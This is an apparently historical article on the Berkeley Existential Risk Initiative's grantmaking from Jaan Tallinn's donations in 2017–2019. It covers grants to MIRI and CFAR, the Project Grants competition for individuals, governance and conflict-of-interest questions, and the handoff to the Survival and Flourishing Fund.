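# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grants from Jaan Tallinn's money, 2017–2019, and their move to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

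## How BERI was founded and came to give away Tallinn's money, 2017

From 2017 to 2019 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a small charity in California, gave away money that came largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn first tried to turn his personal giving into an institution through BERI. The grantmaking passed to a new body, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in 2019 and 2020. SFF still lists Tallinn as a funder of grants in its 2026 round, often beside Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

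An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from a research center at the University of Cambridge, describes its subject somewhat more broadly, as risks that could lead to "civilizational collapse or human extinction". This is broader because a civilization might collapse and recover. Advanced artificial intelligence and engineered diseases are the usual examples of existential risks. BERI's founders meant to help with existential risks in general but began with AI safety alone, because that was where they had experience.

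### Tallinn and Critch

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer. LCFI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from another Cambridge center, describes him as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, and as a co-founder of CSER and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. He had also invested in the AI company DeepMind and sat on its board.

Tallinn described his giving in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a public conversation with Nathan Labenz at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He said he had been persuaded by Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog writing on recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system able to improve itself might keep doing so until nobody could turn it off. He gave seed money to people who seemed smart and shared his aim, and gave more if they stayed and became productive.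 Over about ten years he had supported between 10 and 20 organizations and projects. Almost all were nonprofits, because he thought that anyone who pursues both profit and the good of the world ends up trading one off against the other.

In 2017 Tallinn decided to give on a larger scale. He explained, half-jokingly, that he thought it quite likely the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in holding on to a fortune until money became meaningless. To give quickly, he needed help deciding who should get the money. He approached BERI, saying he wanted to "institutionalize" himself. BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, joked that Tallinn counted as one of the institutions working on existential risk that BERI existed to help.

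Critch has a doctorate in algebraic geometry from UC Berkeley and researches AI, including what happens when two parties with different beliefs and preferences jointly build a single AI agent to act for them (Filan 2020). He ran BERI as its volunteer executive director on top of a full-time research job, and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. But when BERI announced in August 2019 that it would hand off the grantmaking, it called him "instrumental" in making the grants that Tallinn's donations had funded.

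### Why a donor would use a charity

Regranting means giving away money that a donor has supplied for that purpose and choosing who receives it. The donor benefits from other people's judgment and doesn't have to look for recipients, question them, send the payments or keep the records himself. But he gives up control, because the money legally belongs to the charity once he has given it. The charity's directors decide where it goes, however closely they listen to him.

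BERI is a public charity, one of the two kinds of charitable organization that American tax law exempts from income tax under section 501(c)(3). The other kind, the private foundation, typically gets its money from one person, family or company, and faces stricter rules. Under the usual test, a public charity must draw about a third of its support from the wider public, measured over five years, and most of a very large gift from one person does not count toward that third. A public charity may pass money on to other charities, but if it takes nearly all its money from one rich donor, it risks legally becoming a private foundation. This limit soon mattered to BERI.

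### A service bureau for researchers

Critch founded BERI to give academics help that their universities were slow to provide. Giving away Tallinn's money was not part of the original plan. In its 2017 proposal to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, BERI described its work as "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support" to researchers and advocates. It planned for its main client to be UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control and in line with human values. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had also shown interest.

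BERI helped with everyday tasks. University staff could not assist with CHAI's first conference, which was held at short notice and outside office hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also paid a contractor to take over CHAI's website from Smitha Milli, who had built and maintained it and was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley. The contractor usually made changes the same day. The proposal asked for money to hire more such people: a machine learning engineer to reproduce published results and prepare CHAI's software for release, a Python developer, a typesetter, an illustrator, and a generalist for odd jobs. BERI would normally try each of them on small projects for about two months before offering anything larger. Critch was to vet every task for its impact and for whether someone else would do it anyway.

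Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the funder's page on the resulting grant, gives much the same rationale. The funder's staff had the impression that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative services. A small outside charity can hire a web developer, for example, within a week.

The proposal barely mentions grantmaking. Its budget has three parts, each covering a year and a half: $162,490 for core operations, $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI, and a "stretch" sum of $245,810 for contractors to do additional work. None of these is a fund for grants to other organizations. The closest the proposal comes is a list of things BERI might do with more money, which includes grants to sponsor visiting researchers, funding for workshops, office snacks, and help with booking travel.

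The service work went ahead as planned, and BERI grew. FHI (2017) reported in the third quarter that Kyle Scott, who had been central to its operations for several years, was leaving for BERI. In December, BERI helped FHI put on a lunch about AI safety at NIPS, a large machine learning conference.

### The start-up money

BERI incorporated in February 2017 and received its first outside money within weeks. Critch had asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from members of the effective altruism movement, for $50,000. The fund's *March 2017* payout report records a grant of $14,838.02 on 21 March, which was all the money the fund then held. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, which pays out grants that the account's advisors recommend) provided the rest. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager acknowledged that the investigation had been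 light. The manager thought the idea made sense, knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and expected to be able to check the results in a year or two, but did not look much into whether someone else would have provided the money.

By the time of the proposal, BERI had roughly $50,000 available: about $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded it $403,890, which exactly covered the budget for core operations and the CHAI contractors but not the stretch money.

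### The first grants and who paid for them

On 25 September 2017 BERI announced a grants program and its first two grants, $100,000 each to the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The date comes from Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2018), compiled mainly from BERI's own blog and reports. Two smaller grants followed, and by the end of November BERI had made or approved $270,000 in grants.

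Someone other than Open Philanthropy very probably paid for the autumn grants. Open Philanthropy had given its $403,890 in start-up money for core staff and for the work with CHAI, and the $270,000 in grants would have used two thirds of it. BERI's other funds in the middle of the year came to about $50,000, part of it borrowed. Rice names no donor for the grants, and the earliest gift from Tallinn in the chronology is from December. According to its *Transparency* page, BERI publishes donors' names only with their explicit permission and reports the other donations as an anonymous total.

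Tallinn is the most likely source of the $270,000, though this is an inference. By his own account he began to scale up his giving in 2017, and he went to BERI for help with it. He had also co-founded one of the first two recipients, the Future of Life Institute, but this is weak evidence because the institute would have been an obvious choice for almost any donor in the field.

### "Deserving trust"

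On 19 October, less than four weeks after announcing the program, BERI published a post by Critch titled "What we're thinking about as we grow - ethics, oversight, and getting things done". According to Rice, its ethics section referred readers to two essays Critch had posted on his personal blog earlier that year, before the grants program existed. The essays' argument comes from decision theory, which is unusual for a charity's statement of ethics.

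In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, Critch starts from a well-known puzzle in which you may take either box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if a very good predictor foresaw yesterday that you would take only A, and nothing otherwise. People who take both boxes get $1,000 and people who take only A get $1,000,000, even though the money is already in place and taking both seems certain to leave you $1,000 better off. Critch says the mistake is to assume, without noticing, that you know you are in front of the real boxes. If the predictor worked by imagining you, then for all you can tell, you may be making the decision in his imagination yesterday, before the million has been placed.

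He then changes the puzzle to be more like ordinary life. Suppose the predictor reads you perfectly only 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. A tenth of a million dollars is still far more than $1,000, so you should still leave the second box alone. Anyone who gives you a valuable opportunity in the hope that you won't exploit it has made a similar prediction about you, so you should treat them well even after you have the benefit, and even if they will never find out.

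Many philosophers would reject the first step. They take both boxes because, they argue, nothing you do today can change what someone did yesterday. They regard the million as a reward for being a certain kind of person, which is no reason to give up the money in the other box now. The argument also depends on the numbers, and works at 10% because the opportunity is worth a thousand times the temptation. In general, the chance that the other person has read you correctly must exceed the temptation divided by the value of the opportunity. If betrayal would gain you half as much as the opportunity, they must be right about you more than half the time, and if it would gain you just as much, the argument fails. Critch presents the argument as a reason to be loyal on top of caring about the other person, not as the only reason.

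The second essay, *Deserving Trust, II*, has no mathematics. Critch begins with his father, who kept every promise he made to his son. He then proposes a test for when people who have trusted you can no longer watch or punish you: whether they would have trusted you had they pictured what you are about to do. He insists that this differs from managing your reputation: "Optimizing perceptions today just isn't good enough for deserving trust yesterday." He wanted close colleagues to work by this standard. Writing disingenuous grant applications was one of the common academic practices he found unacceptable for himself.

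The test suits regranting fairly well, because a donor gives money based on what he believes about the recipients and never sees much of what they do with it. But the essays offer little oversight, since they set a standard of character that an honest person can apply to himself but outsiders cannot check. The proposal to Open Philanthropy also limited what outsiders could check. BERI planned to record the requests for help it received and its reasons for granting or refusing them, but to share that record confidentially with funders and keep it off its website. BERI did post regular updates on its activities, and in November it held two "meet-and-greet" events, one in Berkeley and one online.

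### Five million dollars

In December 2017 Tallinn gave BERI about $5 million to give away through its grants program. Rice gives this figure, citing BERI's activity update for that month. BERI also received two $100,000 gifts that it could spend as it liked, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation.

Tallinn's donation was more than twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant and about thirty times what BERI had expected its core operations to cost for a year and a half. BERI had planned to lend out typesetters and event coordinators, but by far its largest sum of money was now a fund for grants. Over the following year it made grants to organizations and then also to individuals, for whom it opened a competition called Project Grants. Tallinn remained its largest named donor by a wide margin. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*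 entry, he had given more than $7 million by July 2022, compared with more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

A gift of that size made the rule about public support a problem for BERI. In the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Labenz asked where a donor to AI safety could get the best value for a dollar, and Tallinn brought up BERI. He said he could not easily give it more himself because his share of its funding would become too large, and that it might help if other people joined him. He did not mention tax law, but the remark fits the limit on a public charity with one dominant donor. BERI's founders had already set up a second legal entity, the BERI Support Fund, in January 2018, a month after the gift, to work alongside the charity in its grantmaking.

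## Grants to MIRI, CFAR and other organizations, 2017–2019

BERI held about $7.6 million in net assets at the end of 2017, much of it from Tallinn's $5 million gift, and over the next two years this fell to $2.9 million. According to BERI's tax filings, its revenue fell from $8.3 million in 2017 to $1.7 million in 2018 and $0.9 million in 2019, while it spent more than $3.5 million a year over those last two years. Part of the spending went on staff, services to researchers and grants to individuals, and the rest went on organizational grants to charities and universities. Two Berkeley nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), received most of the publicly announced organizational grants.

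| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Launch of the grants program |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Launch of the grants program |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | – |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
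| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | MIRI's end-of-year fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | – |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |
| August 2018 (announced) | CFAR | $600,000 | Unrestricted, over two years |
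| April 2019 (announced) | MIRI | $600,000 | – |

Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* covers the grants up to early 2018. CFAR and MIRI announced the two later grants, CFAR in its *August Newsletter* (2018) and MIRI in a 2019 post. Rice lists the Future of Life Institute's $50,000 separately from its $100,000 and cites a different BERI post for it, so it was very probably a second grant rather than an instalment of the first.

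The grants in the table add up to $2,575,000. CFAR received $1.6 million, or 62%, and MIRI received $800,000, or 31%. The Future of Life Institute received 6% and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 1%.

BERI almost certainly made grants that the table doesn't list. Intellispect, a website that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, counts 18 grants worth $5,923,837 between 2018 and BERI's filing for 2022. The table accounts for $2.1 million of that, and the grant that started the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accounts for about $2 million more. Subtracting two small grants from 2022 leaves roughly $1.7 million, some of which BERI may have given after 2019. Even if BERI gave all of this to other organizations by the end of 2019, CFAR and MIRI would still have received more than half of its grants to organizations, excluding the one to SFF.

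### What the recipients did

MIRI does mathematical and theoretical research on how to get AI systems that are more capable than people to do what their designers intend. In 2019 it was hiring researchers, and it expected BERI's $600,000 and a larger grant from Open Philanthropy to be important in its decisions about growth.

CFAR runs workshops, usually several days long, that teach techniques for reasoning and making decisions. Its connection to existential risk is less direct, but some of its workshops bring people into AI safety research. In the summer of 2018, CFAR and MIRI jointly ran one of these, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. Graduates of earlier years had gone to work for MIRI and other AI safety teams. CFAR staff also helped run summer programs for mathematically gifted teenagers.

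CFAR expected MIRI to reimburse it roughly $215,000 for the fellows program and a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, according to CFAR's overview of its finances for 2018 and 2019. Some of the money BERI gave MIRI may therefore have paid for CFAR's workshops.

The $100,000 grant for LessWrong 2.0 supported a new team that was rebuilding LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. CFAR was the project's legal home, but LessWrong raised and managed its own money, and CFAR does not include it in its accounts. Without this grant, CFAR's share of the table's total falls to 58%.

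The other recipients in the table got much less. The Future of Life Institute funds research and campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is a scientific society for AI researchers, and BERI helped pay for two of its meetings on the ethics and safety of AI.

### The venue in Bodega Bay

The largest grant in the table, $800,000 in January 2018, paid the down payment on a property in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. According to Timelines Wiki, CFAR announced on 27 February that it had acquired a permanent venue. Its staff and volunteers spent a few months renovating and decorating. By August the venue had opened and hosted the summer fellows program. CFAR had scheduled its first ordinary workshop there for September and had already received more than 100 applications.

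CFAR spent $2.6 million in 2018, of which roughly $1 million, or about 40%, went to buying and renovating the venue. BERI's $800,000 venue grant therefore covered more than three quarters of the venue's cost that year. BERI supplied half of CFAR's revenue of about $2.2 million. This is consistent with the announced grants, as the venue grant and the first half of the two-year $600,000 grant add up to $1.1 million.

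CFAR got its building, but it was short of money by the end of 2019. It expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020. It had about 12 months of funding, including expected grants, and aimed for 18. Open Philanthropy, which had given it about $500,000 a year since 2016, had decided to stop its general support after a final grant of $375,000. CFAR was looking for new donors to avoid major cutbacks, and it planned to ask SFF for $225,000 a year.

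### Who decided and who checked

BERI's board of directors was legally responsible for its grants. In the 2018 competition for individuals, the judges' recommendations needed the approval of both a "First Grant Fund Committee" and the board, according to *Project Grants Program*, a summary by the grant directory Grantable. Organizational grants probably needed both approvals too, because the committee's name suggests that it oversaw a pool of money and not just one competition. If so, either body could block a grant.

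Critch ran BERI and played an "instrumental" part in making the grants. Siviq's *Andrew Critch*, a list drawn from tax returns, shows that he also chaired the board in 2018 and 2019, and the board had to approve the grants. Such overlap is common in small charities, but it makes the board a weaker check.

BERI described its second legal entity, the BERI Support Fund, as a way to increase oversight of grantmaking. Rice repeats this in the *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and adds "(how?)". The fund's tax return for 2018, which Siviq reproduces, helps answer that question.

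The fund was a "Type I supporting organization", a charity that supports, and is controlled by, another charity. American tax law counts such an organization as a public charity because of the charity it supports, so it doesn't have to show that it has many donors. It can therefore accept a very large gift from one person, which was difficult for BERI, but the law forbids the donor to control it.

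In 2018 the fund received property worth $1,532,801, which it sold for about $19,000 less. The public copy of its tax return omits the donor's name, but Tallinn may well have been the original source. He said that year that he could not easily give more to BERI directly, and the only foreign activity the fund reported was fundraising in Europe. The fund also reported a gift from a related organization, so the property may have reached it through BERI.

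BERI could appoint most of the fund's directors, but the board's decisions needed no outside approval. The directors could approve or refuse grants from the fund's own money. The return lists no power over grants that BERI made from its own account, and a supporting organization would not normally have one. In 2018 the directors began some investigations, finished none, and approved no grants. The fund's expenses that year were $3,984. It therefore paid for none of the 2018 grants in the table, including the $800,000 for the venue.

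A second board is most useful as a check when its members are independent of the first. The fund's three directors were Critch, the president; McKenzie Ashkie, the treasurer, who earned $13,079 from BERI that year; and Raymond Arnold, the secretary. BERI also did most of the fund's administrative work. These ties make it more likely that the fund mainly served to solve the tax problem and added little, if any, oversight. BERI closed the fund in 2022.

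### The reasons BERI gave

BERI published little about why it chose these organizations. Rice's chronology, which draws mainly on BERI's own posts, gives at most a few words on the purpose of each organizational grant, such as general support or the development of LessWrong 2.0. It doesn't explain why BERI preferred one organization to another, or why it granted $800,000 for a building rather than for researchers' salaries.

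The stated aims of a grant could be general. CFAR said it would use its $600,000 grant toward a goal it shared with BERI, "reducing risk from technologies that may pose significant civilization-scale dangers". The phrase comes almost word for word from the mission statement in BERI's tax filings, and would fit nearly any grant BERI was allowed to make. BERI published much more about its competition for individuals, including the criteria and how many hours the judges spent.

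BERI's financial reporting is also least complete for the years when it gave the most to organizations. Its transparency page has annual reports from 2020 onward. The page has audited accounts for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023, and accounts for 2019 that an accountant reviewed but did not audit, but no accounts for 2018. The tax returns for these years are public, but they don't explain why BERI made a grant.

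MIRI announced BERI's $600,000 grant in the same post as a grant from Open Philanthropy of $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy had already awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017. Together, Open Philanthropy's two grants raised its support for MIRI from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019.

Open Philanthropy said it had set the amount by averaging the votes of a small committee of staff and outside advisors who knew the organizations. For several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, this had replaced the recommendation of a single program officer. Averaging limits any one member's influence. In a committee of five, a member who raised their vote by $500,000 would raise the grant by $100,000. But it also gives members a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants a grant of $1 million and expects the others to vote for less can pull the average up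 by voting for $2 million.

Open Philanthropy told outsiders that several people had set the size of its grant by averaging the amounts they voted for. The average doesn't show their reasons, since two members can vote for the same amount for opposite reasons. MIRI's post has no comparable account of BERI's grant and doesn't give the period it was meant to cover.

The Long-Term Future Fund disclosed more about its grants in the same month. It gave $150,000 to CFAR and $50,000 to MIRI, and Oliver Habryka, the main investigator of the CFAR grant, published an explanation, according to Timelines Wiki. The fund's *April 2019* report also lists grants that its managers had recommended but that the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had to approve them, turned down.

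### Ties to CFAR and MIRI

Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI. The two organizations received 93% of the money in the table, and he chaired the board that approved it. He had no obvious financial interest, since BERI paid him nothing, but people can favor old colleagues and institutions they helped build without earning anything from it.

BERI's formal safeguard is the conflict-of-interest policy in its bylaws. According to the Support Fund's return, which Siviq reproduces, the Fund required its directors, officers, committee members and key employees to sign a statement every year that they had read its own policy and would comply with it. Where required, they also had to disclose financial interests and family relationships that could lead to a conflict. Such rules cover a director who owns a share in a grantee or is married to its manager, but they can easily miss one who founded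 the grantee some years ago and is still friends with its staff. Rice's chronology doesn't mention Critch stepping aside from any decision on CFAR or MIRI, though a small charity might not announce it if he had.

In April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative and put Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's leading figures, in charge of it as a volunteer. The announcement included no specific plans, according to the *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Four months later, while Salamon was running the program, CFAR announced its $600,000 grant from BERI. The timeline contains no evidence that she had a say in BERI's grants.

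Some of BERI's own money probably went to CFAR. According to Intellispect's summary of its 2022 tax return, BERI granted what was left to another organization for a similar program. It made two grants to American organizations that year: $70,125 to CFAR for Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong, and $20,996 to Survival and Flourishing, SFF's sibling. The CFAR grant is the better match for a community program, while the other better fits the leftover money from grants to individuals, which BERI also passed on that year.

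The best evidence that BERI's choices were reasonable is that other funders made them too. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund both supported MIRI and CFAR in these years, so a grantmaker without Critch's history could well have picked the same two. The other funders' grants give less support to the amounts BERI chose. BERI gave CFAR twice as much as MIRI, whereas Open Philanthropy gave MIRI nearly three times as much as CFAR in 2018 and decided in 2019 to end its general support for CFAR. The field was also small enough that funders and grantees often knew one another, so agreement among the funders is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen independently.

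Critch's ties also had an advantage, because he knew from experience how CFAR and MIRI worked. For organizations he was less sure about, BERI sought testimonials to help it form an opinion. In December 2018, in *Seeking information on three potential grantee organizations*, Critch invited anyone with direct experience of IPR, Leverage or Paradigm to fill in a form and to pass it on to others who might have useful feedback. None of the three is among BERI's known grantees.

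## Grants to individuals, 2018–2019

In 2018 BERI awarded 18 grants to individuals, totaling $799,465, about as much as the $800,000 it had given CFAR for the venue in January. The grants came from Project Grants, a competition with published rules on who could apply, how much they could request and what kind of people would judge the applications.

When BERI (2017) asked Open Philanthropy for start-up money, it expected to support individual researchers as well as CHAI and FHI. On 1 December 2017 it announced an "experimental" program called Computing Grants. The name suggests money or credit for computer time. Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives the date of the announcement but no rules or amounts, and it records no awards before it ends in April 2018. BERI may have folded the program into Project Grants, since the directory Grantable lists computing resources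 among that program's uses.

### Who could apply, and for how much

BERI announced the first round of Project Grants on its site and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Applications were due by 30 June 2018. The grants were for people whose projects were directly relevant to BERI's mission and who needed less oversight than a typical contractor. A project could be a book, a research paper, an educational video, a conference, a reading group for science students, or a period of operations work for an existing organization. People in any country could apply if they had a working knowledge of English.

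A grant could cover both project expenses and a salary. BERI capped the total at $300,000 a year and the salary at $150,000 a year, each multiplied by the share of working time the person would give to the project.

| Time on the project | Maximum grant per year | Maximum salary within it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (8 hours a week) | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 25% (10 hours a week) | $75,000 | $37,500 |
| 40% (16 hours a week) | $120,000 | $60,000 |
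| 100% (40 hours a week) | $300,000 | $150,000 |

To reach the maximum grant, an applicant therefore needed expenses at least as large as the salary. A writer who worked 40% of the time and had $10,000 in expenses could get at most $70,000, not $120,000. Grantees could also ask BERI to hold back part of the grant and use it to pay their expenses or contractors, so that they didn't receive this money as income.

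BERI also limited grantees to 50 hours of work a week for BERI and other employers combined. Someone with a 40-hour job could take on a project for 10 hours a week without reducing their hours at the job, but for a 20-hour project they would have to cut the job to 30 hours. BERI wanted written notice that the employer agreed.

Applicants at universities and public charities had an easier time than applicants at companies. BERI let these employers keep all the intellectual property from a project, partly to simplify negotiations and partly because it welcomed the growth of knowledge about existential risk in other charities. It could not do this for other employers. An engineer at a technology company could still apply, but might have to get the company to offer terms BERI would accept.

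### The risk of having to pay the money back

Grantees who didn't finish their project had to send BERI a report on what had gone wrong and what they had learned. BERI could ask for the money back only if it felt both that the grantee had not made a strong effort and that the lessons were not particularly valuable.

An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum objected that this rule could undo much of the grants' benefit. The commenter suspected that the program would be valuable largely because it gave people enough financial security to take on worthwhile projects, and argued that people who saw a real chance of having to return the money 6 or 12 months later would not feel secure. The commenter asked whether BERI could check in regularly, perhaps monthly, and assure grantees that they were doing enough.

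Even a small risk of having to return a grant might put people off. Suppose a grantee has received $60,000 in salary and puts the chance of having to return it at 5%. The expected loss is $3,000, which seems tolerable for a grant of that size, but a grantee who did have to return the money would owe the full $60,000 after spending much of it on rent and food. They may also have cut their hours at another job to do the project.

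BERI replied that it was quite unlikely to ask anyone for money back. It would try to choose people with integrity who would make a good-faith attempt. It expected several projects to fail but thought the lessons would probably still justify the expense. It offered "particularly nervous" grantees monthly or quarterly check-ins, or an agreement at the outset on what would count as a strong effort.

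The offer of an agreement at the outset is the better part of this reply. A low probability of owing money doesn't help much when the debt could be so large and BERI alone judges the effort. A grantee who knows the standard in advance can make sure to meet it. But grantees had to ask for such an agreement, and people who have just won a grant may not want to tell the funder they are worried about being judged lazy. BERI could easily have given all 18 grantees a written standard.

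BERI did not intend to supervise the people it paid closely, so it protected itself mainly by picking people it could trust. The rule on returning money was for cases in which it had picked wrongly.

### How BERI chose

The round had two phases. In the first, people applied online and could ask one or two others to send in a recommendation. A selection committee then ranked the projects and funded them from the top down until it had used up its $750,000 budget.

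The committee's members were anonymous. BERI promised that there would be at least three, each with a year or more of experience in leadership, management or research at an institution working for humanity's long-term survival. BERI also promised that at least 21% of them would come from outside BERI. According to Grantable, the committee had three members, so a single outsider would have been enough to keep this promise, and the other two members could have outvoted that person.

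Anonymity makes it easier to turn people down in a field where judges and applicants often know each other, and it protects judges from lobbying. But it prevents outsiders from seeing whether a judge was an applicant's friend or former colleague. This was a real drawback given Critch's ties to the organizations that BERI funded most heavily. BERI could have reduced it by publishing the judges' names after the awards, or by saying how the judges handled applications from people they knew.

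Funding projects in order of rank can favor expensive ones. A $150,000 project, which uses a fifth of the budget, is funded before five $30,000 projects ranked just below it, even if the five together would do more good. The committee could correct for this by ranking expensive projects lower, and cost-effectiveness was one of its criteria.

Grantable lists eight other criteria, and about half of the full list concerns the applicant more than the project. The committee considered the applicant's skills and achievements, the quality of their past work and its similarity to the proposed project, and their commitment to "long-term futurist causes". It also considered what the referees said and how competent they were. The remaining criteria were the project's likely and potential impact, its possible downsides, its fit with the round, and what would happen if BERI didn't fund it.

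These criteria suit a funder that doesn't plan to supervise its grantees, since a person's record is some guide to how they will work on their own. They also favor people already active in the field, because a newcomer with an excellent idea would have had no record of commitment and perhaps no referee known to the committee. BERI gave no weights for the criteria, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

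BERI planned to notify the winners by 31 August and then give them time, in a second phase, to negotiate shorter hours or an intellectual property agreement with their employers. If any had not done so within four weeks, BERI could invite people from a shortlist instead. The committee's choices were only recommendations until the First Grant Fund Committee and BERI's board approved them. After paying a grant, BERI assigned a "Grant Investigator" to make sure the grantee met its requirements.

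### 55 applications in 77 hours

BERI received 55 applications and funded 18 of them, or 33%. The grants ranged from $1,900 to $150,000, with a mean of about $44,400. These figures come from Grantable's summary of the round.

The total was $49,465 over the $750,000 budget, slightly more than the average grant. BERI had said it might adjust the budget depending on the quality of the applications, so the committee probably liked more projects than the original budget would cover.

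Most grants must have been well below the cap for a year of full-time work. The mean grant would have paid the maximum full-time salary for about three and a half months, with nothing left for expenses. The largest was half of the $300,000 maximum. The budget BERI had chosen made this unavoidable, because it would have covered only two and a half grants at the maximum.

The review took about 77 person-hours, or 1.4 hours per application. If all three judges read every application, they spent an average of 28 minutes each on it, or less if the 77 hours include time spent contacting references, consulting advisors and asking applicants for more information.

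The committee probably didn't divide its time evenly. If it rejected the 25 weakest applications after half an hour each, it had a little over two hours for each of the other 30. That is enough time to read a proposal, look at the applicant's earlier work and talk to a referee. It isn't enough to do much to check whether a technical research plan would succeed, which may be one reason the criteria gave so much weight to applicants' records.

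How much this matters depends on the size of the grant. Spending a day on a $1,900 request would have been wasteful, since the judges' time could easily have cost as much as a bad grant. A $150,000 request deserved far more than 1.4 hours, but the total doesn't show whether it got more. Overall, the committee awarded about $10,400 per hour of review.

### What the grants paid for

Grantable names no recipients but lists the program's subjects, which include AI alignment, AI policy, forecasting AI progress, modeling uncertainty in AI, and building communities around rationality and effective altruism. Another subject is "circling" for existential risk researchers. In circling, people in a group talk about what they are feeling and noticing at that moment. BERI also paid for training and for attending conferences.

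One project was probably a forecasting platform. Lagerros (2019), in *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform*, reported that he and Ben Goldhaber had received money from BERI to support better decisions about existential risk through forecasting. He didn't say which BERI program it came from, but he was writing five months after BERI was due to notify the winners, and prediction platforms are on Grantable's list.

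As a first step, Lagerros and Goldhaber set up a site for forecasts about AI, meant to help organizations that work on AI safety and policy make decisions. The site was live by the end of January 2019. Its users included researchers from OpenAI and UC Berkeley and some "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Lagerros and Goldhaber held biweekly online workshops to improve the group's models and forecasts, and gave the best commenters biweekly prizes of $400 and $200. If biweekly means every two weeks, the prizes would cost $15,600 over a year, about a third of an average Project Grant. The organizers were inviting applications from more people with a strong forecasting record or experience in thinking quantitatively about AI progress.

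The platform fits the competition well because two people had an idea, needed little supervision and had something working within months. But Lagerros was trying to recruit users when he described it, and it was still an early version. To judge whether the grant achieved its purpose, BERI would need to know whether any safety or policy organization made a better decision because of the forecasts.

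BERI could find out what its grantees had done because its grants came with tracking requirements. However, its transparency page lists no report on the outcomes of Project Grants, and its annual reports start in 2020. BERI expected several projects to fail and thought the lessons would be worth the expense. By not publishing those lessons, it kept most of their value from other funders and researchers.

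In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people it had helped, mostly through its collaborations with 14 universities, about what difference its help had made, and 28 replied. They reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time. The people who replied may have been the most satisfied, and they had reason to be kind to an organization that was helping them. The survey also provides very little evidence about Project Grants, since BERI had helped 47 of the 58 in 2021 and chose the other 11 for their close involvement with it before then.

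### After the first round

BERI meant to improve the competition. It admitted that the forms for referees had been unclear, and the committee mentioned possible changes to the criteria. But BERI seems never to have held a second round. Grantable still lists the program with grants of up to $150,000 and no published deadline. That amount matches the largest award of 2018 and is probably not a current offer.

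BERI later supported researchers mainly through institutions. Teesside University's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* describes a project on existential risks from AI that ran from January to December 2021, and doesn't present it as a grant to an individual. In 2024 BERI made five grants totaling $2.06 million, all to organizations, according to Grantable's summary of its tax return. The largest, $1.52 million, went to MATS Research in Berkeley.

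## The move to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and SAF, 2019–2020

In August 2019 BERI announced that it would stop making grants to charities from Tallinn's money. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, shared the notice on the EA Forum on 27 August. BERI planned to hand the work to "one or more other teams and/or processes" outside BERI but didn't name any. Critch would oversee the handover and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding existential risk grants through other grantmakers.

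The notice covered only grants to charities. BERI would still make grants to individuals as part of its collaborations with research groups. It had not decided whether or when to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like Project Grants.

BERI gave no reason for the decision in the notice. The most likely reason is the public support rule, since BERI could hardly have kept making grants at the same rate without another large gift from Tallinn. Critch's limited time for BERI may have mattered too.

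### An account at a community foundation

The successor fund opened within two weeks. On 9 September Oliver Habryka, who led the team rebuilding LessWrong, invited charities to apply in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019). The fund planned to give away $1 million to $2 million in that round.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), BERI had started it with a grant of about $2 million from BERI's program for organizations, using money from Tallinn. The grant was two and a half times what BERI had given CFAR for its venue.

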